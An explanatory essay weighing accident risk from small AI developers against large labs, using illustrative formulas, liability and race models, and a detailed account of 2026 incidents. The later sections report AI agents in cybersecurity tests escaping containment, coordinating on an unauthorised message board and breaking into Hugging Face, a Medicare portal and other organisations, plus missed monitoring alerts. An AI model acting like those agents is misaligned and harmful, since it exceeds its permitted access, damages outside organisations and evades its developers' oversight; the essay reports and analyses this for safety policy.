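# Safety practices at small AI startups and large laboratories, and the risk each poses

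## Who counts as a small developer, and how to compare the risks

A few large companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Startups, university groups and teams of a handful of people train smaller models or alter models that others have released. People who worry about serious accidents disagree about which of these developers are more likely to cause one, and about whether the law should cover the small ones at all. Some expect developers with little money, few staff and light regulation to be more careless. Others see more danger in the largest companies, which build the strongest systems and use them most. A third group would exempt small developers from most rules because it expects the burden of those rules to outweigh their benefits.

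California's law on the most powerful models offers a workable definition of "serious". According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the concern is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incident reports that leading AI labs had recently disclosed. So nobody can settle the dispute by comparing the number of accidents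 per developer.

Lawmakers still have to decide which developers their rules cover. In *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new requirements, Tam lists a California law in force since January 2026, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and yearly audits in Illinois from 2028, and notes that the proposals in Congress have yet to become law. Congress may act soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, and that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and foreign rules, identifies disagreements over definitions and scope as an obstacle that has held up legislation before.

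Some critics say AI bills cover too few developers, and others say they cover too many. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest models and warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, posted that a draft federal bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Both concerns could be valid, because a law could miss some dangerous small developers while burdening others that are harmless.

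### The technical terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). More training compute has generally meant a more capable model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that this still holds, but that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is probably becoming less reliable.

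A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. US state laws instead count a general-purpose model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Outsiders can inspect such a model, which helps research, but they can also alter it for harmful ends. They usually alter it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, at a small fraction of the original cost. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that its model gains some of the stronger model's ability. Both techniques make a developer's spending a less reliable guide to what its model can do.

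A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most commitments in these frameworks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

### What "small" can mean

A developer can be short of staff, revenue, capital (money raised from investors) or computing power. These shortages often occur together, so the word "small" usually covers all of them, but they affect the risk of accidents differently. A developer with few staff may have nobody free to check a colleague's work. Lack of money limits what a developer can spend on security or outside testing. Lack of computing power, however, makes a developer safer because it limits what the developer can train from scratch.

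Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after he left OpenAI, shows that a company can be small by some measures and very large by others. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion in July 2026, when it announced an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia. SSI said the money would let it multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that it had raised $7 billion. Co-founder Daniel Levy described the combination of few staff and a great deal of computing power as the plan: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer" (quoted in Dina, 2026; "cracked" is slang for highly skilled).

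This firm is tiny by sales, and its team is also small, according to Levy, but its capital and planned computing power put it much closer to the frontier companies. These measures don't show how careful its staff are. A law that measures size by revenue alone will treat the company as small. A forum post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, names it as the obvious beneficiary of such a rule. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed a different measure in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' summary, its framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI income exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Such a developer would be covered even without customers if it spent enough on research.

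A team of five might download an open-weight model and fine-tune it to do biology or write software. The team is small on every measure, but its budget is a poor guide to what its model can do because somebody else paid to train the original. The model's potential danger depends mostly on the abilities of the original and what the fine-tuning added.

Other firms train no models and build products on another company's model, such as a startup that sells a medical assistant. People often call these firms AI startups too. Their mistakes can hurt customers, but they don't decide what the underlying model can do, and they usually can't change its parameters. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in comments to a California working group that different AI policies need different criteria for whom they include. Its example was that a lawmaker might worry far more about stifling innovation where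 many small startups are trying to bring AI into fields such as health care. Rules about severe accidents from powerful models have a different target.

A small developer is best defined as a firm or team that trains or substantially modifies AI models and earns less than $500 million a year, the threshold above which California's law places additional duties on developers of frontier models. This definition excludes firms that only build products on other companies' models. It includes Safe Superintelligence, though "well-funded startup" is a more informative label for that company because it has raised enough money to train very large models. A large lab is one of the few companies that train the most capable models and earn more than $500 million a year.

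### Per action, per developer, in total

A novice driver is more likely than a taxi driver to crash on any given mile, but the taxi driver may have more crashes in a year because he drives much further. To find out which group causes more of a city's crashes, we also need to know how many drivers are in each group.

Claims about AI developers mix up the same three quantities. "Small developers are careless" is a claim about the chance of error each time a developer does something risky. "A large lab is more dangerous than a startup" compares one developer with another over a year. What the public is exposed to is the total risk from all the developers of a kind, and neither claim settles that. A simple formula connects them:

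**Expected accidents a year = developers × share with a dangerous system × risky actions each × chance of an uncaught error per action**

A dangerous system is one that could contribute to a serious accident. A risky action is anything a developer does with such a system that could lead to a serious accident, such as releasing it, giving it internet access, or testing its hacking skills on a live network. An uncaught error is a mistake that gets past every check and causes the accident. Misuse by outsiders counts toward a developer's risk only if the developer's own mistake allowed it, such as weak security around the model's parameters.

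The numbers in the following table are illustrative. They are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not estimates.

| Illustrative case | Developers | Share with a dangerous system | Risky actions each, per year | Chance of an uncaught error per action | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large labs | 5 | 100% | 100 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Small developers | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
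| Small developers, dangerous systems more common | 100 | 30% | 10 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

In the first two rows, the small developers are five times as careless per action, but each group causes one accident every two years on average. The large labs look much worse when developers are compared individually, with 0.1 expected accidents a year for each lab against 0.005 for the average small developer, a ratio of 20 to 1. Even a small developer that has a dangerous system has an expected 0.05 accidents a year, half the figure for a lab. All of these comparisons are accurate, but the choice of which to quote can change who an audience thinks is dangerous.

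The fivefold gap in carelessness could come entirely from weaker checking, even if staff at small developers make no more mistakes than staff at large labs. Suppose, again for illustration, that people everywhere get 1% of risky actions wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of those mistakes at the large labs but only 50% at the small developers, then 0.1% of risky actions end in an accident at the large labs and 0.5% at the small developers.

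In the third row, developers are as careful as before, but the share of small developers with a dangerous system has risen from 10% to 30%. This triples the small developers' total, to three times that of the labs. The share could rise because building a dangerous system takes less computing power; the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expects that the computing power needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall. It could also rise suddenly if a large lab released a strong open-weight model, so some of the risk attributed to small developers may begin with a decision at a large lab.

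A well-funded startup fits neither group's figures. If one such company took 100 risky actions a year, like a large lab, but had a small developer's 0.5% error rate, it would produce 0.5 expected accidents a year, as many as all five large labs together. This combination is hypothetical, since a rich startup could spend its money on very good checks, but an average over a hundred small developers would hide a company like that.

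The formula counts accidents but not the damage they do. Comparing harm means multiplying each group's total by its average damage per accident, which may also differ between groups. If an accident at a large lab did four times the damage, because the system was more capable or ran in more places, the first two rows would no longer be tied, and the labs' total harm would be four times as high. Damage per accident could also be lower at the labs, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, which a developer can't do to copies of a model whose parameters it has released.

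### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how many errors small developers let through per action, compared with large labs. If they let through five times as many, the case that small developers are riskier is strong. If the ratio is closer to one, the large labs' greater activity matters more. Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, so the evidence has to come from accident records in other industries, research on software teams, and developers' visible safety work.

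Capability matters at least as much. With the illustrative figures above, small developers' total number of accidents per year is five times the share of them that have a dangerous system. If that share were 1%, they would cause an average of one accident every 20 years. Someone can therefore think that small developers are careless and still think they pose little risk to others.

People who agree on everything else still disagree about the cost and reach of rules. A rule that halves the chance of an uncaught error would prevent 0.25 accidents a year if applied to the five labs, and five companies would pay for it. Applied to the hundred small developers in the second row, it would prevent the same number of accidents, but a hundred firms would pay, 90 of which have no dangerous system. EconoTimes reported Sacks as saying that richer organisations can absorb such costs more easily than small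 firms and independent developers. If a regulator can tell which ten developers have the dangerous systems, only those ten need to pay, and the rule would prevent just as many accidents.

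## The case that small developers are the more careless ones

People who expect small developers to let more errors through point mainly to the conditions these developers work in, which can lead to errors even if the staff aren't reckless. A small developer usually has less to spend on testing than a large lab, and less to lose in court. Its funding may run out within a year or two, and it may employ nobody whose job is to object.

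Shadid (2025), in *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?*, wrote that small companies can increasingly get the computing power that frontier models need, and that the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law could lead to "leaner startups that aren't bound by the law embracing risky experimentation". He favored "fair rules" for startups rather than an exemption. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a position paper on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), raises a similar concern that hobbyists who build on other people's models "may lack the resources, incentives, or oversight" to keep the original safeguards in place. Neither Shadid nor the position paper offers accident figures, so the strength of the case depends on how plausible the mechanisms behind it are.

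### The fixed cost of safety work

Some safety work costs about the same whoever does it. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires much the same specialists whether the developer has fifty customers or fifty million. Suppose a large lab has a budget of $5 billion, a startup has $20 million, and a testing programme costs $5 million. The programme would take 0.1% of the lab's budget but 25% of the startup's, so the startup would have to give up far more of its other work to pay for it.

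Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, most of them at startups, and concluded that organisations like theirs often find the recommended practices for responsible development too costly. One example is training several versions of a model and releasing the best. Big technology companies often do this because a model trained twice on the same data can have different defects each time. Only the interviewee whose company most resembled big tech reported doing so. The engineering director of a pet-care startup said the company couldn't afford to. Each time it retrained its model on a larger collection of dog videos, performance dropped in ways the team couldn't predict.

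A lack of standard tools makes safety measures slower and more expensive to add, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety. This may particularly affect developers who build on open-weight models, because most closed models that companies offer over the internet come with some safety features, such as content filters.

However, a developer with a simple system needs fewer tests. A model that only sorts dog videos, for example, doesn't need to be tested for the ability to design a virus. Small developers can also choose to attempt less. Two language-learning startups in Hopkins and Booth's interviews limited their products to reduce risk, though this may have made them less interesting to users. Fixed costs therefore matter most for a small developer whose model has broad abilities, such as a team that fine-tunes a strong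 open-weight model. That team may need to test for nearly as many risks as the original developer did, on a tiny fraction of the budget.

Hopkins and Booth's interviews show how a shortage of money can lead to weaker checks, but they can't show how large the effect is. The interviewees mostly built things like shopping recommendations and property tools, and the harm they discussed was mainly biased output, which is very different from an accident that kills 50 people.

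### Less to lose

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that the threat of a lawsuit gives such a firm too little reason to be careful. In its example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

In Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *L* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as care increases. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A firm with assets *A* smaller than *L* can never pay more than *A*, so if it considers only its expected costs, it minimises *x + p(x)A*. Each extra dollar of care then saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care. Shavell found that firms with very few assets take no care, and that care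 then rises with assets.

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 million would cut its probability from 1% to 0.2%. A firm that could pay in full would reduce its expected liability by 0.8% of $1 billion, or $8 million, so it would take the precaution. A firm with $50 million in assets would save only 0.8% of $50 million, or $0.4 million, so it wouldn't. The break-even point is $250 million in assets. Many small developers have less than that, but a startup that has raised billions has more until it has spent nearly all of the money.

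These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so taking the precaution would free it from liability. This lowers the break-even point in the example to $200 million, though the firm with $50 million would still skip the precaution. Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence.

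A shortage of assets also affects whether a firm starts something dangerous. Shavell imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on others. Such firms may not buy insurance either. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses he would otherwise never have to pay.

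Later economists found an exception. Following earlier work by Beard, Miceli and Segerson (2002) pointed out in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that a dollar a firm spends on care is a dollar no court can take from it later. This makes care cheaper for a firm that expects to lose everything after an accident, and can even lead it to spend too much. But the discount equals the probability of the accident, so at 1% it is one cent per dollar, far too little to change the decision of the firm with $50 million. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* adds that firms never take excessive care when a precaution makes an accident smaller but no less likely. Limiting a new AI model to a few hundred users may be a precaution of this kind.

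Miceli and Segerson also considered what happens when lawsuits are expensive. If a firm's assets don't cover both sides' legal costs, victims have no reason to sue, so the firm takes no care. A hobbyist who fine-tunes models at home could easily be in this position.

A founder's personal stake is a better reason to expect care. Many founders have most of their wealth and reputation in one company, and a serious accident would probably destroy it, so they have more to lose than the company's cash. But a founder whose company goes bankrupt loses about the same whether the accident did $60 million of damage or $60 billion.

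Large labs can be judgment-proof too. Shavell noted that some accidents could exhaust "even large enterprises". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could do more harm than the whole industry could pay for. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Suppose an AI accident would do $100 billion of harm, and a lab has $5 billion to lose. Cutting the probability of the accident by 0.8 percentage points would be worth $800 million to the public but only $40 million to the lab, so the lab would not spend $100 million on it. Miceli and Segerson add that firms may be able to arrange their corporate structure to shield assets from lawsuits.

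The judgment-proof argument is therefore strongest for harms that a large lab could pay for and a small developer couldn't. An accident causing $1 billion in property damage, the threshold in California's law, is probably in that range. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt any company, large labs have more reason to be careful than small developers, but still far too little. This is all theory, but a study of insurance rules for Texas oil producers tests it outside AI.

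### The race to catch up

A startup with twelve months of cash would use up a quarter of that time if it delayed a release for three months of testing. It also has to persuade investors to fund the next year. Hopkins and Booth report that teams frequently use a model's accuracy to appease investors, and that this may lead them to put off collecting more diverse data, even though a lack of diverse data can bias a model.

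Investors have some reason to insist on care, since a disaster would wipe out their stake. But an investor with shares in thirty startups can afford to lose one if another becomes enormously valuable, and so may want more speed than the founder does.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has five quantities:

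- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is high, a team gains little by cutting safety.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

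The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse/µ*. But its own AI becomes more dangerous if it wins, which gives it an expected loss of *ε/n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s = µ/(en)*, with complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ/(en)*, which grows with both the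 number of teams and their enmity.

In the other two cases, each team knows either only its own capability or every team's. The table below applies the formulas from all three cases to example values, with *µ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
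| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities raises it too, and the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team has a reason to take more risks if it knows it is weak, and to hurry if it is leading and knows that a rival is close behind.

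The case in which each team knows only its own capability best fits the worry about small developers. Each team chooses *s = c/(en − e + 1)*, up to a maximum of 1, so below that maximum a team with half the capability takes half as many precautions. However, the weaker teams' carelessness does no harm, because the most capable team always wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Extra teams can even make the race safer, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

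When every team's capability is public, a small developer could do harm by pressuring the leader to cut safety. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, *e*, again up to 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Only the gap between the first two teams matters here, so a developer far behind makes no difference.

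The model therefore supports the claim that weaker competitors cut more corners, but not the claim that their corner-cutting causes the disaster. The second claim requires that a developer who is behind can build something dangerous without finishing first, which may well be realistic but is not part of the model. Large labs also face competitive pressure. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

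### Many independent decisions

Teams in the race model cut safety because they want to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group whose members can each act alone can make dangerous decisions even if every member wants only the common good. Each member estimates how much good an action would do on balance, and some estimates are too high. If the action is harmful, the most optimistic member may still take it, even if everyone else decides against it.

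If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would then have about a 16% chance of going ahead. With four developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with forty it is 99.9%.

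One of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Releasing an open-weight model has the same structure, because one developer can decide to do it and nobody can recall the copies.

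The number of developers who could make such decisions appears to be growing. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 research-led AI startups that raised $40 billion in three years. Radical Ventures is an investment firm, so it may benefit from describing a boom, and not all of these startups will build anything dangerous. The developers' errors also aren't fully independent. If forty developers read the same test results and talk to the same experts, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the true probability will be lower than the formula gives.

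This argument also doesn't show that small developers are careless. Every developer in the example has the same 16% chance of error, and a large lab is as likely as any other developer to be the optimist. The argument does support a concern about total risk, since small developers could far outnumber large labs. Developers who know about the problem can reduce it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four developers should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than 0. By the formula, this lowers the chance of the harmful action from 50% to about 9%.

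Some critics defend independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now see as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have deferred too much to authority, in which case a bias towards independent action would have been a useful correction.

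Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions usually limit the damage one person's optimism can do. A promising drug molecule, for example, has to pass many tests before it reaches patients. He also thinks small companies have less need to worry than large ones, because regulators can deal with a small company's harmful product after its release, but can't easily remove one that a large technology company has released to many people at once. But he makes exceptions for new technologies, weakly regulated areas and rare disasters, and considers future AI to be all three. His reassurance about small companies also depends on being able to withdraw the product, which isn't possible with an open-weight model.

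### Fewer people to object

In a team of six, the person who wants to release a model may also have tested it. Hopkins and Booth found that individual staff outside big technology companies generally have more power to make decisions, but that their organisations have less developed processes for checking models for bias. The interviewees considered communication one of their main protections against mistakes, but none of the organisations had written down its best practices for it.

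More staff doesn't guarantee better checking. Earlier research cited by Hopkins and Booth found that people at big technology companies often had to work within weak accountability systems that responded only to outside pressure. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners across the industry often lack the training and organisational support to do responsible AI work well. An employee of a small firm may be able to fix a problem the same day she notices it, but is more likely to be held back by a lack of time to look for problems.

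Pressure from outsiders could make up for missing internal critics. Where regulation is unsettled, fear for their reputation is often a main reason developers take safety measures, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Some small firms feel this strongly. The chief executive of a machine-learning consultancy told Hopkins and Booth that biased models were the "biggest business concern" for companies adopting the technology, and most of the other interviewees worried about them too. Yet the interviewees' methods for finding and reducing bias were consistently underdeveloped. Reputation probably does even less to restrain an anonymous team that gives its model away, because it has no customers to lose and journalists may never hear of it.

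Small developers also tend to assume that someone else will catch their mistakes. Several of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees relied on users to overrule their models' bad outputs, although earlier research had found that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that developers who build on other companies' models often trust those companies to prevent failures because of their reputation. If the supplier and its customers each expect the other to check the output, an error can reach the public without anyone having looked for it. This can happen with a supplier of any size, but a small developer is less likely to have a separate team that would notice the missing check.

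## The case that the largest labs are the greater danger

People who worry more about the largest labs argue that these companies' resources make them dangerous even if their staff are careful. The labs have the strongest models and the most computing power, and they use those models heavily inside the company, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off. An ordinary mistake there can do more damage than gross carelessness at a startup. Because a large lab takes so many risky actions each year, it needs a very low error rate to be safe. The main evidence for this view is a series of incidents in 2026, which suggest that the labs haven't achieved such a rate despite their money.

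The largest labs' models take a huge number of actions. When Anthropic looked for unauthorised internet use by its models in 2026, it searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did. OpenAI's comparable search covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Most of those runs were surely harmless, but a small developer short of computing power couldn't produce anything like that number.

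All of the incidents involved AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks and operate software themselves. During training or testing, agents entered outsiders' computer systems. The reported harm fell far short of California's definition of a serious accident, but the incidents show how errors get past the checks at rich, well-staffed companies.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

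In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it did neither. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

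OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to a test of the same kind, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and closed the gaps they had found. When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't yet know about the message board or understand what it meant. Agents regained internet access on 8 July.

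Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert, and the company said so publicly the next day.

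OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had also given agents tasks that may have had no solution. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

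These failures could have happened without advanced technology. A safety tool the company owned wasn't running, and a warning one team had seen didn't reach the people who decided to restart the tests. But an attack of this size couldn't have happened at a developer with little computing power. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough computing budget to run for days, and Wijk and colleagues thought this partly explained how the agents could organise such ambitious joint projects.

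OpenAI now requires the monitors on all training and tests in which its most capable models use software tools. It is also writing clearer rules about which warnings staff must escalate and who can stop a run. Responders to a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The outside check on this account was narrow. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days without payment, but OpenAI set the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI is therefore the only source on which staff saw which warning. It has a reason to play down its failures, though what it has admitted is already unflattering.

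### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age reported that documents released by the Australian government show a slow response to the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the message about a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email, so the government caused part of the delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breaches public in late September, according to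 The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned to notify people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and says it will notify affected organisations at once. It told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

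### Four labs and one contractor

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. Anthropic found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it examined. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and wrote to the three organisations four days later. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

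All three breaches happened in test environments built by a startup called Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed for months. Anthropic acknowledged that both could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly.

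A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as partly a "failure of operational security". The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had been working hard on security since April, and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that effort overlooked tests, especially those that outside firms ran. For most of these outside tests, Anthropic only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since paused and restarted them. It now asks the firms to verify that the environment is sealed, tell the model explicitly which systems are off limits, and monitor every run as it happens.

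Anthropic also had to correct its first account, which shows that a prompt report can be wrong in a company's favour even when the company is trying to be open. Its initial search had missed some transcripts that contained a fourth breach, from January. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It later concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that their targets were real, and that it should have been more cautious about what the models believed.

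Irregular's other customers had the same trouble. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an outside company, which Meta attributed to a configuration error by the testing firm. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI about an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack. Willison notes that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May, but Google confirmed this only after the other three labs had disclosed their cases.

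Irregular says in its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that its engineers chose a fictional company name for a test and missed, through "human oversight", that it matched a real web domain. The test environment had internet access, so some models attacked the real site. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a customer's release. It puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and argues that they were hard to spot because logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious behaviour by design. It plans to document each test's set-up with its customers, recheck fictional names before every run, and create an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

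Parts of this account are incomplete. Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario and says later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic reported that its three breaches came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. The Record notes that Irregular's post examines only that one. The difficulty of reading logs also doesn't explain why nobody checked the internet connection. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls closing off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular has since cut its tests off from the internet completely, according to Semafor's source.

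The accident supports both the view that small firms are careless and the view that large labs are the danger, because it needed mistakes by both. The startup left the connection open, while the labs built the models, switched off the models' safeguards and didn't check where they were running. Small developers and their suppliers also each expect the other to look for errors, but here the customers were four of the richest companies in AI. Because they shared a supplier, its weak practice affected all four. Such failures don't always involve a small contractor. Anthropic noted that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model in the institute's own tests.

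The table gives the dates for the main incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Incident in 2026 | Breach | Company learned of it | Company notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July |

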